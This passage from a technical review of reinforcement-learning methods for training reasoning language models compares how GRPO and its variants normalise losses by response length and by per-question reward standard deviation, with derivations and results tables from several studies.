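| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long during training. Dividing the loss by length would directly have shortened correct answers and lengthened wrong ones, but wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to difficulty, since hard questions need longer responses and produce more errors. R1-Zero had learned to answer most of the questions that the base model got wrong, so its remaining errors probably came from harder questions, which should have widened the gap further. Something therefore lengthened all responses, either useful reasoning or a habit that spread from wrong answers to correct ones.

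On nearly half of the questions for which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work in writing, responses with this extra text were no more accurate than those without it. The comparison used 100 sampled responses per question.

### Evidence from other models

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked at where the growth comes from. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One method was GRPO. Two others repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own responses. The first raised the probability of correct responses, and the second also lowered the probability of wrong ones.

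With GRPO and with the method that used both correct and wrong responses, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers lengthened slightly. When the model trained only on correct responses, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones. This fits the prediction that a weak penalty on long wrong answers lets them grow. But all the runs that used wrong answers also divided by length, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dividing by length from the effect of training on wrong answers.

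*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It compares averaging within each response with averaging over all tokens, keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation in both cases. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each response made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training was stable.

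They trace the difference to how much lengths vary between responses to the same question. The standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the base model at the start of training, but 0.45 times the mean for the distilled model. If all the responses in a group have the same length, dividing the loss by length cannot favour one over another.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found little effect with the same distilled model, even in runs where the bias should have been strongest. They trained on only correct or only wrong responses, so that the opposing pressures on length could not balance, and then repeated the runs with Liu and colleagues' correction.

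| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | With the division | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong responses only | 34.95% | 33.18% |
| Trained on correct responses only | 34.01% | 33.65% |

Mu and colleagues also tested each model with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768, which lowers the scores of models that write long responses. For the model trained only on wrong responses, the tighter limit lowered the score by 5.3 percentage points with the loss divided by response length and by 4.9 without the division. If the division had greatly lengthened the model's responses, these two drops should have differed more.

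Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, report a matching pattern for accuracy, with averaging over all tokens helping Qwen3 base models but making little difference to versions that had already been trained further. These results suggest that the division matters most early in a model's training, when its responses to one question range from a few lines to several pages.

### Dividing by the total number of tokens

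DAPO, the training recipe that introduced dynamic sampling, keeps a divisor that depends on length but shares it among the responses:

$$\frac{\sum_i \hat A_i\, s_i}{\sum_j |o_j|}.$$

Within a group, all tokens in correct answers now have the same weight, as do all tokens in wrong answers. Some length bias remains because the total length includes the response's own length. If each of eight responses is equally likely to have 100 or 1,000 tokens, the divisor is on average 23% larger for a long response than for a short one, compared with 900% larger under GRPO. If the total covers a batch of 512 responses, the difference falls to 0.3%.

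The effect also depends on whether the total covers one question or the whole batch. The formula above sums over one question's group, so questions with long responses still get less weight. A batch-wide total is the same for every question and behaves almost like Dr. GRPO's constant. Software may also compute the total over part of the batch. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, notes that its code computed the total separately for each local batch, so results varied slightly with the size of that batch.

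Averaging within each response spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over its tokens, while token averaging gives each token the full penalty, however long the answer. Some writers attribute the resulting length bias to token averaging instead. *What Broke & Why*, for example, explains the bias by the thinly spread penalty but recommends averaging within each response as the cure.

*EviRover* (2026), which studies models that act over many steps, makes a more careful case. Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages sum to zero over responses, but not over tokens. If wrong answers are three times as long as correct ones, their tokens carry three times as much total weight. The paper adds that a few very long responses can dominate an update. Huang and colleagues describe the same imbalance as a coupling between the sign of the advantage and response length.

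A long response has more total weight because it contains more choices. This imbalance does not by itself bias the gradient estimate, since REINFORCE weights tokens in the same way and follows the exact gradient on average. But when the samples come from an older policy or clipping drops some tokens, an excess of negative weight can push the policy away from where it was. Long responses also add noise, even when the samples are on-policy.

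Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called balanced aggregation. It averages the loss over all the tokens in the correct responses and separately over those in the wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. This restores the balance between correct and wrong responses without favouring short responses within either group. Questions with long responses still get less weight.

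The experiments compared the three schemes on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per question and everything else unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks at the best point of each run and after step 500, the last.

| Model and training set | Within each response (best, last) | Over all tokens (best, last) | Balanced (best, last) |
|---|---|---|---|
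| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-Math-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Token averaging reached a higher peak accuracy than averaging within each response in three of the four settings, but its final accuracy was lower in three. Balanced aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three settings and the highest peak in two, so the claim that it improves performance "consistently" is too strong. In most cases, the schemes differed by less than the drop in accuracy from a run's peak to its end. Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging works better when response lengths vary a lot, and worse when correct and wrong answers differ greatly in length.

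### VL Norm and the case for dividing

Dividing by length helps offset the higher variance of long responses' gradients. A response's score is a sum of noisy terms, one per token. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and similar in size, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to $|o|$. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) checked this by sampling 128 responses to a mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B. In the part of the network measured, the squared distance of each response's gradient from the average grew roughly in proportion to length.

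When several measurements of one quantity differ in precision, the most precise unbiased average weights each by the inverse of its variance. He and colleagues apply this rule to the responses in a group and multiply response $i$'s gradient by

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M} \cdot \frac{1/|o_i|}{\sum_j 1/|o_j|},$$

where $M$ is a constant. They measure noise as the standard deviation of the update divided by the length of its average. By this measure, VL Norm and GRPO are equally noisy, and DAPO and Dr. GRPO are noisier. For a group split evenly between responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 1.74, so a constant divisor would need about three times as many responses for the same precision.

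They also say that VL Norm is unbiased because the weights $x_i$ always add up to $1/M$. This would follow if the lengths were fixed in advance, or if responses of every length had the same average gradient, but the length is part of the sampled response. Within a group, $x_i$ is proportional to $1/|o_i|$, as in GRPO, so VL Norm's update for each question differs from GRPO's in size but not in direction, and it favours long wrong answers if GRPO's does.

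Suppose the policy in the earlier example has one parameter for the probability of a correct answer and another for the probability that a wrong answer has 1,000 tokens instead of 100. The second parameter has no effect on the success rate, so its true gradient is zero. With $p = 0.25$, short and long equally likely, large groups and $M = 1$, VL Norm's average update is 0.19 for the first parameter and 0.077 for the second, so it pushes towards longer wrong answers two fifths as hard as towards correct ones. With a constant divisor, the second parameter's average update is zero.

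The same assumption affects their account of the other methods. They describe GRPO's average update as the true gradient multiplied by a number that shrinks as responses get longer. Under that description, GRPO learns more slowly late in training but does not favor long or short answers, so the length bias that Liu and colleagues identified cannot appear.

VL Norm does correct the size of the update, so questions with long responses no longer count for less than questions with short ones, and updates don't shrink as responses lengthen during training. The second benefit is probably small, since Adam compensates for slow changes in the size of the gradient.

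He and colleagues tested the divisors on Countdown and mathematics, using the same standardized advantages throughout. The table gives the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint over eight attempts, with responses limited to 3,072 tokens.

| Divisor | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (GRPO) | 81.1% | 82.7% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
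| Total tokens (DAPO) | 80.0% | 80.4% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 78.1% | 79.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| VL Norm | 84.7% | 82.1% | 50.6% | 59.0% |

The constant divisor, the only one of the four without length bias, came last in three settings. On Countdown, responses often ran into the length limit, and He and colleagues think these long, failed responses dominated the gradient. In runs that divided by a constant or by DAPO's total, the policy also tended to become suddenly more random, and accuracy then dropped. He and colleagues cite the developers of GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model for text and images, who also found averaging within each response more stable than averaging over tokens.

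VL Norm's lead over GRPO is less clear, since it did better in two settings and slightly worse in the other two. A version with weights proportional to $|o_i|^{-0.75}$ scored 51.7% and 59.2% on mathematics but only 79.7% on Countdown with the larger model, so small changes to the method affected the results about as much as the choice between methods. On Countdown, DAPO with VL Norm needed 375 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO alone reached after 1,000.

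These results are consistent with the derivation. Dividing by length biases the update but also makes it less noisy, as using a critic does in PPO. With 10 responses per question and lengths that vary tenfold, the reduction in noise may matter more than the bias.

### Collapsing responses under GSPO

Clipping can upset the balance between correct and wrong answers. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, which makes training more stable for models that route each token through only some of their parameters. Its probability ratio is

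$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

The exponent keeps the ratios of long and short responses on a similar scale, but it also puts a factor of $1/|o_i|$ back into the gradient.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a model for text and images with GRPO and GSPO under the same settings. Responses lengthened under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. They regard GRPO's length bias as not very significant, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. GSPO loses that balance because it drops many more tokens than GRPO and, with a common setting, drops more wrong responses than correct ones. In their runs, a correct response left the update once its ratio had risen by 0.25%, but a wrong one left once its ratio had fallen by 0.2%. The remaining updates mainly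 push the model towards short correct answers.

The training data mattered too. When they added competition mathematics, which needs longer reasoning, responses lengthened even under GSPO.

Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the factor.

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
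| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The larger model improved from 59.2% to 76.3% on AIME 2025. The model that handles images averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks with LUSPO, 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO.

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO remove the same factor, yet responses became shorter with Dr. GRPO and longer with LUSPO. This is consistent with the algebra, which determines the direction of the bias for correct and wrong answers separately, but not for the average over both. A change in average length is therefore a poor test of whether a method has a length bias.

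### Longer responses and accuracy

How much a length bias harms a model depends on whether longer responses are better. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with penalties of various strengths on long responses, which produced policies with different average response lengths. Accuracy usually rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% when trained without a penalty, with responses of more than 12,000 tokens. For the distilled model, the pattern persisted when they doubled the length limit at test time, so truncated responses do not explain it in that model.

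A method that lengthens responses can therefore improve a model whose responses are shorter than the length at which accuracy peaks, but hurt one whose responses are already longer. This may be why accuracy was higher with LUSPO's longer responses, yet did not fall when wrong answers became shorter under Dr. GRPO.

In one attempt to control length, Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question and trained only on the eight shortest, expecting responses to shrink, but they grew. They suspect that leaving out the long responses also removed the penalty on long wrong ones. Dividing by length weakens the same penalty to a lesser degree, so the result supports the original critique.

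As responses lengthened, the most common answer among many samples was correct on more and more questions, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising. Accuracy declined beyond the peak because individual responses differed from that answer more often, not because the models' reasoning had become worse overall. Someone who samples many responses and takes the most common answer can therefore benefit from lengths that would lower the accuracy of a single response. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, two of the three models had not reached a peak. Over the range of lengths tested, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% to 35.6%, and that of Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%.

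## Whether per-question standardization helps training

Dr. GRPO drops two divisions at once, so comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a question's rewards. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes the implied objective, but it can still raise the success rate faster. Some controlled experiments have found that it does, while others found no difference or better results without it.

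### Reward variance limits curvature

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the main theoretical argument for dividing by each question's reward standard deviation, which it interprets as setting a separate step size for each question. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where it is high, a long step along the gradient can overshoot and lower the objective. If the curvature never exceeds $L$, a step of $1/L$ times the gradient never lowers the objective.

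Ge and colleagues analyse a simplified policy in which response $j$ has a fixed feature vector $x_j$ and a probability proportional to $e^{x_j \cdot \theta}$. They assume that each question has exactly one correct response and that the trainer knows the exact gradient of the success rate $p$. They then prove that

$$\|\nabla^2_\theta\, p\| \le 4X^2\, p(1-p),$$

where $X$ is the largest norm of any question's feature matrix. The right-hand side contains the reward variance, $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. It appears because every term in the second derivative contains either $p(1-p)$ or $p$ times the probability of one wrong response, which cannot exceed $1-p$. The bound is $X^2$ for a question with a 50% success rate and $0.19X^2$ for one with a 5% success rate, so the harder question tolerates a longer step.

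This bound applies only at the current parameters, where it seems to justify dividing by the variance, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A step that makes a hard question easier also raises its variance, so Ge and colleagues also prove that within a distance of $\sigma/X$ from the current parameters, the curvature is at most $2.5X^2\sigma$. GRPO's update with a learning rate of $2/(5X^2)$ stays within that distance.

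On the question it samples, this update raises the success rate by at least

$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\, p\|^2}{5X^2\sigma}.$$

If the advantage is not divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the reward, the learning rate must be small enough to be safe even for questions with a 50% success rate. The guaranteed gain is then $\|\nabla_\theta\, p\|^2/(2X^2)$. GRPO guarantees a larger gain when $\sigma$ is below 0.4, that is, when the success rate is below 20% or above 80%.

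To extend the result to a whole run, Ge and colleagues assume that the feature vectors of different questions are orthogonal, so that training on one question has no effect on the others. GRPO then has the better average guarantee if

$$\frac52\,\bar\sigma < 1,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma$ over all questions and training steps. The left side is 1.25 if every question stays at 50%, so the condition fails. It is 0.90 if half the questions stay at 50% and half at 5%.

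### Limits of the curvature argument

Reward variance bounds the curvature but does not determine it. For the one-parameter policy from earlier sections, the curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. The curvature is zero at a success rate of 50%, where the variance and the bound are largest.

The theorems also compare guarantees, and a method with a weaker guarantee can still be faster in practice. They measure progress by how small the gradient becomes, which is an imperfect measure of learning because the gradient is also tiny for a question that the policy almost never answers correctly.

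The argument also applies to divisors other than the standard deviation. Another lemma in the same paper implies that $p(1-p)$ grows by a factor of at most 1.65 within a distance of $1/(4X)$. Dividing by the variance with a learning rate of $1/(8X^2)$ keeps the step within that distance, and the guaranteed gain is then larger than GRPO's at success rates below about 16% or above 84%. Curvature therefore supports longer steps on very hard and very easy questions, but it does not show that GRPO's weights are best.

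The orthogonality assumption holds only early in training. Ge and colleagues compared the gradients of 4,950 pairs of GSM8K questions and found them nearly orthogonal at first but increasingly coupled later. They therefore propose IS-GRPO, a variant whose guarantee does not need the assumption. It samples each question with probability proportional to $\sigma$, then applies GRPO's update. This sampling cancels the division by $\sigma$, so the average update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. Without orthogonality, the theory therefore justifies the division only when it is combined with a sampling rule that removes its difficulty weights.

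### Experiments at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Ge and colleagues first checked whether reward variance and curvature are related in a real model. They used the diagonal Fisher information, estimated from squared gradients of log-probabilities, as a substitute for curvature. The rank correlation between this estimate and reward variance was 0.41 when they measured both at the same checkpoint, and close to zero when they measured them at different checkpoints.

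They then compared three divisors, each applied after subtracting the group mean, with eight responses per question. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 MATH problems. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Model and test | Question's own $\sigma$ | Batch-wide $\sigma$ | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easier GSM8K questions | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| 1.5B, harder GSM8K questions | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
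| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| 7B, its own training problems | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

For the smaller model, dividing by each question's own $\sigma$, as GRPO does, scored highest on every test. It beat no division by 4.2 points on MATH level 2, which is more than four standard errors, and beat the batch-wide divisor by 1.8 points on the harder GSM8K questions, which is less than two standard errors. All three methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so tuning did not favour GRPO.

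Most of the gain appeared in the middle of training. The methods performed about equally for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO led the undivided rule by about 7 points on the harder questions, and by step 500 the lead had shrunk to about 3. The condition on $\bar\sigma$ held throughout, including the first 100 steps, so it does not predict when a gap will appear. Ge and colleagues suggest that the questions also need to differ in difficulty. Early on, most questions that produced any update had similar success rates, and dividing by similar numbers has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

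With the 7B model, the three methods finished within 0.7 points of one another, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.6. IS-GRPO scored 87.1%, a point above the next best. The model could solve 68% of the problems before training, so only a few questions still produced updates, and those had similar success rates. Ge and colleagues also mention that AdamW cancels any factor that all questions share, and that groups of eight allow only modest reweighting. But both points also apply to the smaller model, for which the division did help.

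In a separate run on harder MATH problems, the 7B model did better with per-question division. On AMC competition problems, it scored about 6 points higher than without division and 2 points higher than with the batch-wide divisor. This fits the explanation based on varied difficulty, but Ge and colleagues ran each method only once in this setting.

### Noise in groups with nearly equal rewards

The main practical objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies tiny reward differences within a group. Suppose half the responses in a group earn 0.50 and half earn 0.51, perhaps because of an irrelevant difference in formatting. Subtracting the mean alone gives advantages of $\pm 0.005$, so the group hardly affects the update. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes them $\pm 1$, the same as if half the responses were right and half wrong.

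*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gradient from one group. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the bound is $\sigma C$, where $C$ depends on the size of the scores. Dividing by $\sigma$ raises the bound to $C$, however little the rewards differ. The division scales the signal and noise in a group's update equally, so the group's signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. It does harm by giving the noisiest groups a larger share of the batch's update.

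When a checker marks each response right or wrong, the number of responses per question limits how much dividing by the standard deviation can magnify an update. With eight responses, the division magnifies the update from a group with a single success 1.5 times as much as it magnifies the update from an evenly split group. With 64 responses, this ratio can reach 4. With graded rewards, the only limit comes from the small constant that prevents division by zero.

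Wang and colleagues trained models to act over several turns and measured the gradients from questions sorted into six equal buckets by reward variance. The gradient from the rewards grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was about the same in every bucket. Some reward gradient remained even where the variance was close to zero, but it carried almost no useful information. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model trained only on the quarter of questions with the highest variance solved 21.1% of puzzles, compared with 11.0% for a model trained on the lowest quarter.

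These results show that the model learns little from low-variance questions, but they don't show that giving those questions more weight does harm. A more direct test is whether GRPO benefits more than Dr. GRPO from leaving them out. The table shows each method's peak success rate with Qwen2.5-3B, and how much that rate changed when Wang and colleagues kept only the questions with the highest variance.

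| Task | GRPO | Change with filtering | Dr. GRPO | Change with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1% | +9.0 | 12.1% | −0.4 |
| FrozenLake | 70.9% | −3.0 | 23.2% | +0.6 |
| MetaMathQA | 91.2% | +1.2 | 91.2% | +1.4 |
| Countdown | 95.7% | +2.2 | 96.5% | +1.4 |

Only Sokoban clearly fits the noise argument. FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, goes strongly against it. Luck affects the rewards there, so removing the division by the standard deviation should have helped, but Dr. GRPO did 48 points worse than GRPO. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, so the difference may have another cause.

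One possible explanation comes from Wang and colleagues' own theory that training fails when the reward gradient is too weak to outweigh the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which push the model towards reasoning that ignores the question. With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by $\sigma$ at least doubles the reward gradient and doesn't change the other two terms. In low-variance groups, the division can therefore magnify noise while also keeping the penalty from dominating.

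Checker errors also add noise. Hou (2026) argues in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that standardization protects GRPO from a checker that reverses a random fraction $\epsilon$ of its verdicts. On average, these errors turn a reward $R$ into $(1-2\epsilon)R + \epsilon$, and standardization cancels both the factor $1-2\epsilon$ and the constant $\epsilon$.

If a checker flips each reward with probability $\epsilon$, differences in average reward shrink by a factor of $1-2\epsilon$. The standard deviation of individual rewards does not shrink by that factor, because each reward is still 0 or 1, and for hard questions it grows. With 10% errors, a question with a true success rate of 5% appears to have one of 14%, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ rises from 0.22 to 0.35. In large groups, dividing by $\sigma$ then gives this question 1.44 times the weight of one with a 50%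 success rate, compared with 2.29 times under a perfect checker. Without the division, these errors shrink every question's average update by the same 20%, which Adam largely cancels.

In Hou's experiments, GRPO was still robust to moderate noise. With a checker that had a 10% error rate, two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement gained with an accurate checker.

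### The convergence objection

*SeeUPO* argues that when the divisor varies between questions, a proof that the policy improves at every update may not apply. The proof uses a framework called mirror learning, which requires each update to maximize the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty must meet certain conditions, which the paper says a varying divisor can violate.

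Dividing by $\sigma$ can lower a policy's average success rate. Suppose two questions have success rates of 50% and 5%, and the derivatives of those rates with respect to a shared parameter are $+0.10$ and $-0.06$. The derivatives sum to $+0.04$, so the update without division increases the parameter. Dividing each derivative by its question's $\sigma$ gives $0.20 - 0.275 = -0.075$, so GRPO decreases the parameter and the average success rate falls.

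Even so, the division does not prevent convergence in general. With exact on-policy gradients and small enough steps, GRPO still raises its implied objective, the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, but the plain success rate is no longer guaranteed to improve at every step.

The experiments in *SeeUPO* do not show that losing this guarantee hurts performance. The paper uses its method to train Qwen3-14B with three kinds of normalization on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps, and on BFCL v4, which tests multi-turn use of software functions. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts.

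| Normalization | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question's own $\sigma$ | 62.4% | 58.2% |
| Batch-wide $\sigma$ | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| None | 39.9% | 54.3% |

The unnormalized version, which keeps the guarantee, performed worst. The two divisors performed almost equally, so per-question weighting cannot explain most of the gain. The overall size of the advantages is a more likely cause, because these runs included a KL penalty (coefficient 0.002), which has more influence when the advantages are smaller. Rerunning the unnormalized version with a lower KL coefficient would test this.

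### Other controlled comparisons

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, compares the same three options and finds no significant difference in benchmark performance or in the growth of response length. Two features of Mistral's recipe would make a difference hard to detect. It has no KL penalty, so Adam cancels most of any change in the overall scale of the gradient. Its mathematics data also exclude the questions on which the divisors differ most, because Mistral removed problems that earlier models never solved or solved too often. This reduced the set from 501,000 problems to 38,000.

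In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per question. They compared a set of 5,000 easy problems with a set of 5,000 hard ones. After subtracting the group mean, they got better results from dividing by the batch's standard deviation than from dividing by the group's. Ge and colleagues found the opposite with their 1.5B model, although both studies trained partly on easy school mathematics.

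In another experiment, they removed the division by the standard deviation from batch normalization. This helped on easy data, where the rewards soon became almost identical and dividing by their shrinking standard deviation made training unstable. On hard data, the rewards kept varying and the division made little difference. Because the whole batch shared one divisor, this result concerns the danger of a very small divisor, not the weighting of questions.

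Group statistics worked well at every reward scale tested, while batch statistics gave more stable improvement with a larger scale. Standardization removes any constant factor from the rewards, so the dependence on scale must come from another part of the training setup.

Hou trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K for 80 steps, with two runs per variant. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. This lead of 0.3 to 1.8 points is no larger than the differences between repeated runs. Dr. GRPO also removes the length division, which may account for part of the lead. Other choices mattered far more. Tripling the learning rate cut the final accuracy from 52.6% to 37.2%. Before training, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3%. Without those examples, almost every group would have contained only wrong answers,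 leaving no differences in reward to normalize.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, also omitted the division by $\sigma$, describing the undivided advantage as "empirically stronger". They trained models to state how confident they are in each sentence, and rewarded them when the stated confidence matched how consistently they gave the same answer. The reward also included terms for accuracy, calibration and format. A weighted sum of several scores can be nearly equal across a group, and dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies trivial differences most when this happens.

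### Why the results disagree

How much the questions vary in difficulty explains several of the results. If all the questions that produce updates have similar success rates, dividing by $\sigma$ barely changes their relative weight. This fits the lack of a clear effect in the first 100 steps of the 1.5B runs, in the 7B runs on mostly solved problems, and in *Magistral*, but it cannot explain why *Tricks or Traps?* favoured the batch-wide divisor.

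Run length may also matter. Hou stopped after 80 steps, whereas the gap in Ge and colleagues' runs appeared only after about 100. The studies used different models and batch sizes, so their step counts are not directly comparable, but an 80-step run could easily miss a benefit that emerges midway through training.

Whether dividing by each question's standard deviation helps probably depends more on how much of the training set a model can already solve than on the model's size. The division helped a 1.5B model but not a 7B one, though the 7B model did seem to benefit when it trained on harder problems.

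In the agent experiments with Qwen3-14B, unlike in the others, having a divisor mattered much more than which divisor it was. GRPO and a rule with no divisor differ in both the relative weights of questions and the overall scale of the reward gradient. Only a comparison with a batch-wide divisor comes close to isolating the effect of the weights. In the three-run experiments and the agent experiments, switching from a batch-wide divisor to a per-question divisor changed accuracy by between $-1.2$ and $+2.6$ points.

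Variation between runs can easily hide effects of that size or create the appearance of them. In Ge and colleagues' 7B experiment, accuracy at a single late checkpoint varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. GRPO led the undivided rule by 0.8 points at step 500 but trailed it by 0.2 points when accuracy was averaged over the last three checkpoints.

Training recipes differ in how they scale advantages. DAPO keeps GRPO's division by each question's own standard deviation. Mistral subtracts the group mean and divides by the minibatch standard deviation, which it chose after finding no clear winner. Dr. GRPO and the confidence-training method use no divisor. With right-or-wrong rewards and about eight answers per question, the evidence does not clearly favour either a per-question or a batch-wide divisor. The case against a per-question divisor is stronger with graded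 rewards, because the standard deviation within a group can then be arbitrarily small.

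## When normalization changes which policy training settles on

Most of the experiments described so far measure how much a model improves in a few hundred steps, not which policy it would eventually settle on. Davis and Recht argue that the divisor doesn't affect that final policy, but their argument assumes that some policy can answer every question correctly. Some tasks allow no such policy, and penalties, chance outcomes and combined rewards can also make the argument fail. In these cases, normalization can change the final policy, however long training runs.

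### Questions the model cannot tell apart

Suppose a set of questions looks the same to the model, perhaps because the prompts leave out a detail that matters. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If the model gives answer A with probability $x$, its success rate is $x$ on the first kind of question and $1-x$ on the second. The average success rate, $0.7x + 0.3(1-x)$, rises with $x$, so the undivided rule trains the model to always answer A.

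With a difficulty weight $w(p)$, the average update is proportional to

$$0.7\,w(x) - 0.3\,w(1-x).$$

GRPO's weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is the same at $x$ and $1-x$, so the expression becomes $0.4\,w(x)$. This is always positive, so GRPO also ends at "always A". MaxRL divides by the mean reward, so its weight is $1/p$. Its update is zero where $0.7/x = 0.3/(1-x)$, so the model ends up giving answer A 70% of the time. In groups of eight, where MaxRL only approximates the log objective, the figure is 72%.

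The mixed policy is right 58% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 70% for "always A". With eight attempts, it finds the right answer for 98% of the questions, while "always A" still finds it for 70%. Neither policy is better in general, and the choice of divisor determines which one training settles on.

GRPO and the undivided rule agree here only because there are two answers. Suppose three answers are right for 40%, 30% and 30% of the questions. The undivided rule always gives the first answer. GRPO gives it 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, because the weighted pushes then balance:

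$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}} = 1.$$

The average success rate is 38% instead of 40%. Under the log objective, the model would match the proportions of 40%, 30% and 30%, and be right 34% of the time.

### A KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the divisor can change the end point even on a single question. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's success rate. The cheapest way to reach a success rate of $p$ is to make all correct responses more likely by one factor and all wrong ones less likely by another. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $p$ is then $L(p) - L(p_{\text{ref}})$, where $L(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. At an optimum, the marginal reward equals the marginal penalty:

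$$1 = \beta\,\big[L(p) - L(p_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad \text{(plain rewards)},$$

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \beta\,\big[L(p) - L(p_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad \text{(standardized rewards)}.$$

When $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under plain rewards multiplies the reference model's odds of 1 to 9 by $e$, which gives a success rate of 0.23. With standardized rewards, the success rate is 0.45, where both sides of the equation equal about 2.01. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) interpret the difference as a weaker penalty, with an effective coefficient of $\beta\sigma$, in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*

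The second equation has another solution, at a success rate of about 0.967. This one is a minimum, although Vojnovic and Yun describe both solutions as maxima. It is a tipping point above which the reward's pull grows faster than the penalty's, so the success rate rises to 100%. If $\beta$ is below about 0.70, neither solution exists, and the success rate rises to 100% from any starting point above zero.

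Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies the same problem for training in rounds. Each round takes the mean and standard deviation from the latest policy and then maximizes the penalized objective completely. The success rate after round $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{-1/(\beta\,\sigma_{n-1})}}, \qquad \sigma_{n-1} = \sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})},$$

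apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the success rate goes from 10% to 76%, then 53%, then 45%, where it stays. Mroueh proved that every fixed point of this rule is better than the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

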